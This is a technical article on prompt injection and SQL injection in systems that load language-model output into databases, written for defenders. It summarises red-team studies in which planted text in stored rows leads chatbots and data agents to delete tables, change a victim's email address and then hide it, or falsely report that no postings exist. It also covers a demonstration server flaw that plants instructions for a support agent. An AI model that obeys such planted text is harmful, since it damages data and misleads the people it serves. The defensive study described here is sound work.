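# Prompt injection and SQL injection when language model output is loaded into internal systems, and what bulk structured output changes

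## Background: how text from outside reaches an internal database through a model

Many organizations pass emails, support tickets, CVs and web pages through a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to text, and load its replies into databases and other internal tools. Most of that material is untrusted text, meaning that someone outside the organization wrote it or could have altered it. It can do damage both in the model that reads it and in the database that receives the model's output.

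SQL injection is a flaw that lets a database execute part of a supplied value as a command. Prompt injection, a newer danger, is text in a model's input that makes the model depart from the task its developer set. Developers have a dependable remedy for SQL injection, but nobody has found an equally strong one for prompt injection, because databases and models handle their input differently.

### The example: 10,000 customer emails

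Suppose a firm has 10,000 customer emails and wants one database row for each. It sends every email to a model with the same instructions, and the model returns fields such as a category and an urgency score. This is a bulk run, which applies one fixed prompt to many records without human involvement. The firm asks for structured output, which follows a declared format, usually a JSON schema that lists the fields and the values each may hold. In the load step, ordinary code writes each reply to a table named `tickets`.

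| Field | Permitted values | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `ticket_id` | the firm's ticket number | the firm's own system |
| `category` | one of 8 choices | the model |
| `urgency` | 1 to 5 | the model |
| `refund_requested` | true or false | the model |
| `customer_name` | any text | the model |
| `summary` | any text | the model |

Category, urgency and refund_requested are closed fields, which can hold only a number, a true/false value or an item from a fixed list. The name and summary are free-text fields, which can hold any string. The model usually copies the name from the email, so characters a customer typed can reach the database unchanged. The model writes the summary in its own words, but the email influences what it writes.

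The load step attaches the ticket ID from the firm's records, not from the model's output. If the model supplied the ID, an email that mentioned someone else's ticket number could cause its row to be attached to the wrong ticket, whether or not the sender intended it.

### SQL injection and the name O'Brien

Programs send commands to most business databases in SQL (Structured Query Language). SQL injection is a flaw that appears when a program builds a command by joining pieces of text. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for this flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as constructing a command from outside input without neutralizing the special characters that could change the command's meaning.

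No attacker is necessary to see it happen. Suppose the load step joins the customer's name into an insert command, and the customer is called O'Brien. The database receives this:

```sql
INSERT INTO tickets (ticket_id, customer_name)
VALUES (4471, 'O'Brien');
```

SQL uses single quotes to mark where a string begins and ends, so the database engine reads `'O'` as the complete name. It then tries to parse `Brien` as SQL and stops with a syntax error. *Passing parameters to SQL queries*, part of the manual for Psycopg, a driver that connects Python programs to PostgreSQL databases, shows the same failure with the name O'Reilly.

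O'Brien's ticket is lost through no fault of the customer. The error also shows that characters from an email have reached the part of the message that the engine executes. Someone who knows SQL could write text that forms a valid command there, and the engine would run it with whatever permissions the load step has. MITRE lists consequences including reading, changing and deleting data, and in some cases running system commands. According to the same entry, a single attack string in 2008 worked against many different programs and compromised a large number of web servers, which then served malicious code to visitors.

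Checking the name first does not help much. O'Reilly is a common surname that passes any sensible validation, as MITRE points out, and removing the apostrophe would record the wrong name. A program can instead escape the apostrophe, for instance by doubling it, so that the database treats it as part of the string. But escaping rules differ between databases. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, strongly discourages relying on escaping, which its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* describes as frail compared with the alternatives.

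The alternative it puts first is the parameterized query, a query whose command text the developer fixes first and whose values travel separately. In Python, with Psycopg, the insert becomes:

```python
cur.execute(
    "INSERT INTO tickets (ticket_id, customer_name) VALUES (%s, %s)",
    (4471, "O'Brien"),
)
```

Each `%s` is a placeholder. The driver sends the command and the values to the server separately, so the server parses a command that contains no text from the email. The server then treats the name only as a value, even if it contains an apostrophe or a fragment of SQL. According to OWASP, with this style of coding the database will always distinguish code from data, "regardless of what user input is supplied."

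The guarantee covers only values. A program that must choose a table or column name at run time cannot bind that name as a value, and for this case OWASP recommends mapping the input to a fixed list of legal names. MITRE adds that a developer can reintroduce the flaw by assembling and executing a new command string inside the query. Drivers also handle values differently. Psycopg's *Basic module usage*, from the manual for an older version of the driver, describes converting the values into the SQL command itself. The developer writes the same line of code, but the protection depends on the driver's escaping.

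### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to produce a particular phrase instead, and the model did so. Willison, a software developer, compared this with SQL injection and wished for a version of the GPT-3 interface that would accept instructions and data as separate parameters. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

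Researchers classify prompt injection by how the malicious text reaches the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which a malicious user supplies the text as part of the prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in a document, record or page that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker, and the person who runs the model may be an innocent victim.

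Every injection in the ticket example is indirect, because the firm's staff wrote the instructions and started the run, while the customer only sent an email. An attacker needs only the support address, not an account, a password or knowledge of which model the firm uses. The attacker gets no reply from the model, which makes it harder to refine an attempt, though an unexpected refund would suggest that the attempt worked.

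### Why a model has no parameterized query

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words encoded as numbers. Before each request, the firm's program combines its own fixed instructions with the text of one email to form a prompt. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026), a study of the templates developers use to build such prompts, describes the boundary between the parts as "purely textual", meaning that the model receives a single sequence of tokens and has to infer which parts are instructions it should follow.

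Many model services now accept instructions and content in separate fields, but this only superficially resembles the interface Willison wanted, because the service joins the fields into a single sequence, with markers between them, before the model processes anything. Training can teach a model to give more weight to text after one marker than after another, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary."

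Instructions and data are mixed inside the model as well as in the prompt. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that all later computation uses. The same function puts instructions and data into the same vector space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) starts from this fact and proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models of that design. The proof covers only architectures that lack an enforced separation between control and data. Ordinary computers also hold code and data in one memory, as the same paper observes, and they depend on external enforcement to tell the two apart. Somebody might yet build the equivalent for models. The *Lifecycle* survey lists candidates, including typed regions of the context and blocks of data that the model cannot act on, but treats them as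 research directions.

An insert command can store the name O'Brien without the name influencing what the command does. Even a model with perfect labels, however, must let the email influence its output, because the firm wants the email to decide the category, urgency and summary. A rule that the email may never affect the output would be safe but would make the system useless. "Please treat this as urgent, I need my money back today" is phrased as an instruction, but it is also the evidence an honest reader would use to score urgency and mark a refund request. Punctuation can't distinguish a customer who is reporting urgency from one who is trying to set the urgency field.

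### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, once suggested that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). Two years later, in December 2025, the centre's technical director for platforms research, David C, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

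The argument starts from older injection flaws, which can be fixed because the machine handles instructions and data in inherently different ways. These flaws include SQL injection, cross-site scripting, in which planted code runs in a reader's browser, and buffer overflows, in which data overruns its place in memory and can end up running as code. A good fix enforces that existing difference, as parameterized queries do for SQL.

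A model predicts the next token from the text so far, regardless of who wrote it, and has no built-in separation between instructions and data. According to David C, detectors for injection attempts, training that favors the developer's instructions, and markings around the data all try to add that separation. Some of these measures help. Microsoft found that marking data sections makes injection harder. Filters for known bad phrases are less reliable because an attacker can keep rewording a request. Engineers with a web-security background may expect a single fix, because SQL injection has one, and then treat the model's reply as if instructions and data had been reliably separated.

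David C proposes a different model for the problem, the "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than whoever is making a request and wrongly uses that authority on their behalf. The term comes from a story that Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, describes as nearly true. At the timesharing company Tymshare, the compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

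The customer had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did. Hardy explains that the compiler had two sources of authority and no way to keep them apart. MITRE's formal version puts the fault in the same place.

MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* describes a weakness in which a product passes on a request without sufficiently preserving where it came from, so the product appears to be the source.

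The confused deputy problem can be fixed in conventional programs. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose whose authority to use for each file. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize writing to it, so that the customer's output could go only where the customer's own reference allowed. Both remedies need a program that can keep track of which request came from whom. A model cannot do this reliably when it processes the firm's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence, which is why it is described as "inherently confusable".

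The remaining defence is to limit the damage. If a system calls tools based on a model's output, David C advises planning for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The main protection should come from deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of what the model returns. One simple rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Logging also matters, because failed tool calls may show that an attacker is still refining an attempt. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

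Under the privilege rule, a request to the ticket firm's model that contains a stranger's email should have about the same power as the stranger, who can file one ticket. The model needs no database password. The load step needs permission to add rows to one table, and the firm supplies the ticket ID.

David C hedges his claim that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, which is a forecast about a technology that is still changing. The design advice holds as long as some injections succeed, whether or not the forecast is right, and a run of 10,000 emails gives even a rare failure many chances to occur. Even if prompt injection differs from SQL injection, the load step still sends data to a database, where parameterized queries fully prevent SQL injection through values.

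OWASP gives similar advice. Its 2026 list of the ten main risks in LLM applications ranks prompt injection first and recommends designing systems on the assumption that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Steve Wilson, the list's founder, urged "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do" in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026).

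The ranking depends more on judgment than on counted attacks. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI systems, reports that OWASP classified 6,639 incidents and gave them a quarter of the weight, and a vote of practitioners the rest. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would fall out of the top ten. OWASP argues that teams defend against it heavily, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because attackers have so far found easier ways in.

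### Where the harm occurs

Planted text in an email can cause harm by three routes, which differ in the component that fails.

A model may write the database query itself. The ticket run does not do this, but the firm might add an assistant that turns a manager's question, such as how many refund requests arrived last week, into SQL and runs it. Parameterized queries give little protection in that case, because they keep values separate from a command that a trusted developer wrote, and here the model writes the command.

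An output value may reach an interpreter, which is any component that executes or renders the text it receives, such as a SQL engine, a browser, a shell or a template engine. If the load step joins `customer_name` into its insert command, the database can read part of the name as SQL, as in the O'Brien example, even though the text passed through a model first. The same value might later appear on a support agent's web page. A parameterized insert doesn't protect that page, because browsers have different rules about what counts as code.

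Stored text may also reach a later model. An instruction that survived into a summary does no harm while it is stored, but it enters a new prompt when another model reads a month of summaries to draft a report for management, possibly in a system with wider permissions. This is stored prompt injection, and it can happen even when the database works correctly.

In a fourth outcome, the database stores a false record, even though nothing executes and no later model misbehaves. The email causes the model to return an urgency of 5 for a trivial question, or to set `refund_requested` to true when the customer asked for no refund. Both values are valid, so a parameterized query stores them unchanged. Similarly, hidden text in a CV might earn its author a valid but undeserved high score.

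OWASP's list separates improper output handling, which Respan summarizes as the unsafe use of output, from misinformation, which is wrong output that a person or an automated process then trusts. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh in 2026. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest disagreement on the list. The record shows that wrong output often causes trouble downstream, but not how often an attacker caused the error, because the category includes both ordinary model errors and planted ones.

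## When the model writes the SQL itself

An assistant that answers the ticket firm's managers by turning their questions into SQL uses a technique called text-to-SQL. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, define the task as taking a question and a database schema, which lists the tables and their columns, and producing a query whose result matches what the question meant. In their simplest example, "How many orders were placed in 2023?" becomes:

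```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
```

Managers who can't write SQL can get answers without waiting for an analyst, but the firm's database then executes commands written by a model.

### From question to answer

LangChain, a popular framework for building applications around language models, includes a ready-made text-to-SQL component. Its simplest form works in five steps:

1. The program fills a template with its own instructions, the database schema and the user's question, and sends this prompt to the model.
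2. The model writes a query. The program cuts generation off where the query result should follow, because the model would otherwise invent one.
3. The program runs the query on the database.
4. The program adds the returned rows to the same prompt and sends everything to the model again.
5. The model writes the answer.

This version, a SQL chain, runs one query per question. A SQL agent can repeat steps 2 to 4, so text in one result can influence the next query.

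Untrusted text can enter at steps 1 and 4. On a public website, any visitor can write the question. At the ticket firm, a manager writes the question, but the returned rows may include `customer_name` and `summary`, which contain text that customers wrote or influenced. A manager who asks for last week's complaints sends that text to the model without having read it.

Parameterized queries don't solve this, because even if the firm required the model to put values in placeholders, the model would still choose the tables, the columns and whether to read or delete. Tools that detect SQL injection look for input that has changed the structure of a query template. A generated query has no template, and a command that deletes a table can be valid SQL, so these tools may not catch it.

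### Prompt-to-SQL injection

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues were the first to study this problem, which they named prompt-to-SQL injection, in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023). They built a small job marketplace with a chatbot, using LangChain 0.0.189 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One database table held users' names, emails and phone numbers, and another held job postings. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard.

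The researchers chose seven example attacks and ran each 30 times, against both the chain and the agent where possible. Three of the attacks used LangChain's default prompt, which placed no restriction on what a user could request. These three were little more than requests to delete a table, change another user's record and list everyone's details, and the model complied every time. This hardly counts as injection, because nobody had told the model to refuse and the developer had in effect given every visitor access to the database account.

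For the next two attacks, the researchers wrote restrictions into the prompt. One rule allowed only queries that read data, and another limited each user to their own records. The model refused a blunt request to delete a table, and when a user asked for someone else's email address, it wrote a query that returned nothing. But reworded requests got past both rules.

The last two attacks came through stored rows. The attacker submitted a job posting with instructions in its description, without ever talking to the chatbot. The model read the instructions when another user asked about jobs. In one example, the chatbot told that user there were no postings. In the other, the agent changed a victim's email address, which could let the attacker take over the account through password recovery, and then answered the original question as if nothing had happened. This second attack needed more than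 one query, so a chain could not carry it out.

That left 13 combinations of attack and chatbot. The success rate was 1.0 in 12 of them and 0.6 in the other, in which the attack was meant to make the agent falsely answer "no postings". The researchers had tried many attacks and selected seven to present, so a rate of 1.0 means that an attack already known to work kept working. It doesn't estimate how often a new attacker's first attempt would succeed.

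Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues published an updated version of the study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, at a software engineering conference in 2025. They repeated the seven attacks on LangChain 0.1.0, with 20 runs each, and got the same rates. They also reproduced the attacks on LlamaIndex, a competing framework, and tried the restricted-prompt and stored-row attacks on seven models. GPT-4 resisted best, and attacking it took more elaborate text. It withstood the email-changing attack in the first version of the study but not in the second. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address but then revealed the attack in their answer or got stuck in a loop. The researchers attributed this to trouble following complicated instructions, not to detecting the attack.

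To find out whether real software had the same weakness, the researchers hired two security analysts to attack local copies of five open-source applications, with at most three hours each per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that applied. Developers can learn more from some of the combinations that did not apply, because there the application blocked the attack without needing the model to recognize it. Dataherald rejected write queries in its code, so the two attacks that needed to change data could not work. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, which ruled out the multi-step attack.

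### Four defenses and what enforces them

In the original study, Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an online bookshop, reproduced all seven attacks, and then switched on four defenses. Together the defenses stopped every attack, but each worked against only some of them.

| Defense | What enforces it | Attacks it stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database role | the database | the four that changed data | negligible |
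| Query rewriting | ordinary code | the two that read other users' data | 1.87 ms |
| Preloading data into the prompt | code selects the data, but the model may still query | the two that read other users' data | 0.7 ms |
| Second model as checker | a model | the two that came through stored rows | about 0.4 s |

#### Database permissions

A database role is a named set of permissions. The bookshop's developer can open one connection for the chatbot, with a read-only role, and another for the rest of the application. If the model generates a command to delete a table, the database rejects it, however the attacker phrased the request.

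The ticket firm could restrict its assistant further. If its table also records the date each email arrived, the firm can create a role named `report_assistant` and give it this single permission:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (ticket_id, received_on, category, urgency, refund_requested)
ON tickets TO report_assistant;
```

The role can't change anything, and it can't read `customer_name` or `summary`, so no query result can carry a customer's words into the model. The assistant can still count refund requests, but it can't describe complaints in more detail than the eight categories allow, and some managers will miss having that detail.

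PostgreSQL can restrict access to particular columns, as the column list above shows, and to particular rows, although Pedro and colleagues wrote that permissions apply only to whole tables. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) describes how PostgreSQL and SQL Server automatically add a policy condition to each query, for instance that a ticket must belong to the current user's team. Oracle has an equivalent. A firm can also leave the forbidden rows out of a view, which is a stored query that users read in place of the underlying table.

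Row-level permissions work only if the database can identify the user behind each query. Many assistants connect through one account shared by all users, so the account doesn't show which user made the request. Ordinary code has to pass the user's identity from the login to the database, in a form that the generated SQL can't alter. An identity supplied by the model can't be trusted, because one of the successful attacks was a user claiming to be somebody else.

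#### Query rewriting

Rewriting the query outside the database gives similar protection. Code parses the generated query and replaces each reference to a sensitive table with a subquery that returns only the current user's rows. A request for every email address then returns only the user's own. This protection depends on the parser rather than the model, so the parser must correctly handle every SQL construct the model might use.

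*Data Flow Control* (2026) develops the same idea. Its rewriting layer applies policies to the records a result was derived from, so a policy can cover the combined data behind an answer. It handles monotonic queries, in which adding rows to a table never removes rows from the result. These queries cover most analytic work but not all of SQL.

The updated version of the Pedro study replaced database roles with a query checker, because roles can't be installed from inside LangChain. The checker lets only `SELECT` statements through and takes 0.7 milliseconds. It is a good addition to database roles but a poor substitute for them. A checker has to cover every way a statement could change data, including a `SELECT` that calls a function that writes data, whereas the database checks the permission when the write happens.

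#### Preloading

With preloading, the program fetches the current user's data before the conversation starts and puts it in the prompt, so the model needs to query the database less often. In the updated implementation, the model skips the query if it judges the supplied data sufficient. An attacker can still try to get the model to run a query, so unless the developer also removes its database access, preloading works only as long as the model doesn't comply. Without that access, the model can't reveal records it never received. Preloading suits a customer asking about their own account, but not a manager asking about 10,000 tickets, because a long prompt is slow and expensive and may not fit in the model's context window.

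#### A second model as checker

None of the first three defenses stopped the false "no postings" answer, because that attack needed no forbidden query. The database returned what the user had asked for, and the model misreported it. The researchers therefore had a second model, without database access, inspect the returned rows before the main model saw them.

The checker's performance depended on its prompt. On 60 malicious texts, GPT-3.5 detected 55% when it saw only the rows, 88% when it also saw the user's question, and 100% when it had to write down its reasoning first. GPT-4 detected between 93% and 98% with the same prompts. The best version raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results that GPT-4 had generated for the test. It also caught 99.55% of another 1,120 malicious texts.

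Those attackers were not trying to fool the checker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a model-driven attacker revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds to extract embedded secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application code that checked responses before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is a reason to distrust model-based checks, but it doesn't provide a replacement for this one. A filter can search for a known secret, but that kind of search can't show whether a summary of job postings accurately reflects them.

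A more dependable option is to keep the rows away from the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design where one model writes the query and the code for a chart, and ordinary software runs both without showing the data to any model. Instructions planted in a row therefore never reach a model. Information can still leak through the chart, and the user doesn't get a written explanation of the results.

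### Written rules without an attacker

Developers may put the access policy in the prompt and hope that newer models will follow it. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested this with no attacker present. They created plausible job roles for each of 53 databases and gave the model the role's permissions along with the question. The model was supposed to write a permitted query or refuse.

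On BIRD, a benchmark built from large real-world databases, GPT-5 broke the policy on 10.5% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 7.7%. On LiveSQLBench, which has more complex databases, the figures were 17.8% and 13.3%. Violations were also more common on questions that required joining more tables.

Hiding the forbidden columns from the model helped less than one would expect. For GPT-5-mini, the violation rate on BIRD rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. In many of these violations, the model wrote a query using only permitted columns when it should have refused. A database would run such a query without an error, and the user would receive a plausible answer to a different question.

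Fei and colleagues conclude that the database should enforce the policy, though they note that this is inconvenient for users. If the model writes a forbidden query, the database rejects it and the user gets an error, even when a slightly different, permitted query would have answered the question. The system is therefore still easier to use when the model follows the policy well.

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) uses policies that depend on how a query uses a column, so a user may see an average salary but not individual salaries. With such a policy in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 violated it on about 20% of questions in one benchmark and 18% in another. Detecting violations and asking for a new query, up to three times, cut these rates to 0.5% and 5.0% but used about a third more tokens.

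Their own system uses constrained decoding, which blocks unacceptable tokens as the model generates them. Whenever the model is about to write a column name, ordinary code works out which part of the query it has reached and removes the columns the policy forbids there. On the three open models they tested, violations fell to zero, and the system used at most 10% more tokens than plain prompting. The guarantee covers a limited part of SQL that excludes, for example, window functions and `CASE` expressions. The system also needs control over token selection, which the researchers did not have for Claude, and it checks each query separately.

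Letting a model write to the database also risks making the data inconsistent. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested models that were given integrity rules as text, such as a limit of five students per adviser. The models added more checks, but their SQL became more complicated and did not reliably enforce the rules. One generated statement locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row. Some statements contained unfilled placeholders that would have silently corrupted the data. The paper recommends declaring such constraints in the database, where they apply to everything that writes to it.

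### Data agents in 2026

Newer systems, called data agents, plan an analysis, run several queries, write Python code, read files and produce a report. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services (Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent).

The researchers considered attacks by outsiders who contribute data and by insiders who ask the questions. They devised 14 attack techniques and used a model to write 25 versions of each, adapted to real database schemas. They ran 3,075 tests in total, including a comparison of underlying models. An attack succeeded if it caused any unauthorized effect, pushed a reported figure to within 10% of the attacker's target, or made the agent use more than five times the normal tokens or time.

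No system withstood everything. Six of the techniques show how uneven the results were:

| Technique | Four open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL planted in stored data | 0–48% | 0% | 24% |
| False claims about access rights in stored data | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| False facts in database fields | 0–40% | 24% | 8% |
| Misleading document that contradicts the database | 0–100% | 80% | 84% |
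| Request that leads to one very costly query | 4–60% | 24% | 12% |
| Permitted queries combined to reveal protected data | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |

Each system faced only 25 attempts per technique, so one attempt moves a rate by four percentage points. The researchers also fixed the attack texts before testing and did not revise them after failures, though a determined attacker would. The low end of several open-source ranges overstates security because DataInterpreter often failed to connect to the database at all, which protected it from attacks but made it less useful.

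The commercial services resisted unauthorized actions fairly well, and Databricks often cited its policy when it refused. They did much worse when an attacker supplied a document that contradicted the database, because the agent had no guidance on which source to trust. A read-only role doesn't help there, since the agent can report a false number without exceeding its read permissions.

Permissions also don't limit how much work a query can demand of the database. In one test, LAMBDA accepted a request to pair every row of one table with every row of another, each with 13.8 million rows, and stopped responding for half an hour. A time limit on each query addresses this better than any rule about read access, provided the software can cancel a running query, which LAMBDA's could not.

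Permissions on individual queries also don't prevent a user from combining the answers. If a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, and then for the total without the North, the difference is the North's tax. If only one taxpayer lives there, the user has learned a private figure from two permitted totals. Preventing this requires tracking everything disclosed during a session.

The researchers then tested DB-GPT with different models. Ten of the 14 attack techniques succeeded most often with DeepSeek V3.2, but SQL planted in stored data succeeded in 48% of attempts with GPT-5.2 and 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 24% with DeepSeek. More recent models may do better or worse, and a firm that switches models should expect its vulnerabilities to change.

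Wang and colleagues did not test defenses directly, but differences between the agents' designs gave some evidence about them. DB-GPT ran its code in a container, an isolated environment with limited access to the host computer. Attacks that sought unauthorized effects reached the container in 11.3% of cases and never got beyond it. In the other three open-source agents, between 2.7% and 9.3% of such attacks affected the host, the network or files outside the permitted workspace. The container limited how far the damage spread, though it did not make DB-GPT harder to mislead.

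### Letting the model choose from fixed queries

The first recommendation in the updated Pedro and colleagues study is to avoid generated SQL where possible and use parameterized queries or an API. For the ticket firm, a developer could write the queries that managers need and let the model select one and fill in its values:

```python
QUERIES = {
    "refund_requests_since":
        "SELECT count(*) FROM tickets "
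        "WHERE refund_requested AND received_on >= %s",
    "tickets_in_category":
        "SELECT count(*) FROM tickets WHERE category = %s",
}
cur.execute(QUERIES[choice], (value,))
```

The model returns `choice` and `value`. A choice that isn't on the list causes an error. Because the SQL commands are fixed in advance, parameterized queries protect the firm again. At worst, a manipulated model can run one of these two counts with the wrong value. If a query concerns a particular customer, the program should take that customer's ID from the login, not from the model.

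The model may still choose the wrong count or misunderstand "last week", and the manager then gets a correct answer to a different question. Showing the chosen query and its values beside the answer makes such errors easier to notice. If a fixed query returns free text and the program sends it back to the model, instructions planted in that text can still affect the final answer.

A firm that limits the model to a fixed list of queries loses the ability to answer questions its developers didn't anticipate. Dave and colleagues give "Which department has more students than the average?" as a typical hard case, because it needs one calculation inside another. A model that writes SQL can attempt this question at once, but with a fixed list, a developer must already have written a query for it. Developers can extend the list by letting the model choose filters and groupings from approved options,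 but they have to write and test each option.

The loss may be smaller than it looks, because generated queries are often wrong even when nobody interferes. The highest published accuracy on BIRD that Dave and colleagues found was 81.67%, so the queries returned wrong results for almost one question in five. A firm that asks the same 20 questions every Monday has little reason to accept that error rate along with the security risk. An analyst exploring unfamiliar data has more reason to use generated SQL, and can check the query before relying on the answer. In that case, the assistant should use a read-only role with row restrictions, a time limit and no access to free-text columns that the analysis doesn't need.

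## When an output value reaches a database, browser or other interpreter

In the ticket run, a developer has already written the insert command, and the model supplies only the values. A value can still cause harm if it contains characters that have a special meaning in the component that receives it. SQL engines, browsers, spreadsheets and command shells have different special characters, so a name that is harmless in one can break another.

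### Valid JSON and a broken insert

Suppose the model's reply to O'Brien's email includes these two fields:

```json
{"customer_name": "O'Brien",
 "summary": "The customer's parcel has not arrived."}
```

This is valid JSON, and both values are strings, as the firm's schema requires. JSON marks strings with double quotes, so an apostrophe inside one needs no escaping. A double quote inside a string needs a backslash before it, but the parser removes the backslash when it converts the reply into program values. The escaping therefore protects only the JSON, and after parsing, the load step has the same seven characters the customer typed.

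If the load step joins those characters into a command, the insert fails as it did in the earlier O'Brien example:

```python
record = json.loads(reply)
cur.execute(
    "INSERT INTO tickets (ticket_id, customer_name, summary) VALUES ("
    + str(ticket_id) + ", '" + record["customer_name"] + "', '"
    + record["summary"] + "')"
)
```

A customer called Smith would cause the same error, because the summary contains an apostrophe in "customer's". With 10,000 emails, the firm would notice the errors quickly, but it might choose a poor fix. It might delete or escape the apostrophes, or it might ask the model to return "database-safe" text, which would rely on the one component that the email can influence.

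The parameterized version avoids all this:

```python
cur.execute(
    "INSERT INTO tickets (ticket_id, category, urgency, "
    "refund_requested, customer_name, summary) "
    "VALUES (%s, %s, %s, %s, %s, %s)",
    (ticket_id, record["category"], record["urgency"],
     record["refund_requested"], record["customer_name"],
     record["summary"]),
)
```

This insert is safe from SQL injection even if an email completely determines the model's reply. The closed fields also use placeholders, which has no drawback and keeps the insert safe if somebody later loosens the schema.

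OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends parameterized queries for every database operation that involves model output. It also gives SQL escaping as an example of suitable encoding, although OWASP advises against relying on escaping. The firm should use parameterized queries instead.

Inserting a value safely doesn't protect later commands that use it. Suppose a monthly archiving job reads `customer_name` from the table and joins it into a new SQL command, because its developer assumed that text from the firm's own database was safe. The apostrophe in O'Brien is still there, and it breaks the job. Security researchers call the exploitable form of this mistake second-order SQL injection. Every query that uses the name needs its own placeholder for it.

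### Table names, column names and sort directions

Placeholders can't stand for table names, column names or the keyword that sets the sort direction, because the database needs these parts of a command before it can plan how to run it. If a developer writes `ORDER BY %s` and passes `urgency` as the value, the database at best sorts every row by the same text, which leaves the order unchanged.

Suppose a manager can ask the firm's dashboard for "the most urgent tickets first", and a model turns the request into a column, a direction and a number of rows. The developer can list the permitted columns and directions in advance:

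```python
COLUMNS = {"urgency": "urgency", "date": "received_on"}
DIRECTIONS = {"ascending": "ASC", "descending": "DESC"}

column = COLUMNS[choice["sort_by"]]
direction = DIRECTIONS[choice["direction"]]
cur.execute(
    f"SELECT ticket_id, urgency FROM tickets "
    f"ORDER BY {column} {direction} LIMIT %s",
    (choice["limit"],),
)
```

This code joins text into a command, but the text comes from the developer's two lists, not from the model. If the model returns anything else, Python raises an error and no query runs. The row limit is an ordinary value, so it has a placeholder. Some database drivers can instead quote a name so that the database treats it only as an identifier. Quoting prevents injection, but the model could still choose any table the account can read.

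AnythingLLM, an open-source application for chatting with a user's own documents, lacked both protections. According to MITRE's *AnythingLLM has SQL Injection in Built-in SQL Agent Plugin* (2026), the connectors for MySQL, PostgreSQL and Microsoft SQL Server in versions up to 1.11.1 concatenated a table name into the query that looks up a table's columns. Any user who could invoke the SQL agent could run arbitrary commands on a connected database. The record gives a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation as of March 16, 2026. The finder reported the flaw on March 1, according to their account in HackerNoon, *A 56000 Star AI App Shipped With a Textbook SQL Injection Flaw*. The maintainers fixed it, and its public record appeared on March 13.

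The same table name needed different treatment in different connectors. The SQL Server query looked it up in the database's catalogue of columns, where the name is a value and a placeholder works. The MySQL query used a `SHOW COLUMNS FROM` command, where the name is an identifier and a placeholder doesn't work. A developer can rewrite the MySQL query to search the catalogue, or check the name against the tables that users may see.

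Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes a related flaw in a small demonstration server published by Anthropic. The server gave models access to a SQLite database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data, and it inserted input directly into SQL statements. In Trend Micro's example, the body of a support ticket ended the intended row and added a second row marked "open". The second row skipped any screening of "pending" tickets and contained instructions for the support desk's AI agent.

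Anthropic had labelled the server a reference implementation, not for production, and archived it on May 29, 2025. By then, developers had copied it more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro reported the flaw on June 11, and Anthropic replied that archived demonstration code was out of scope. No patch was planned, so anyone who runs a copy has to fix it themselves. The number of copies doesn't show how many are in use or hold valuable data.

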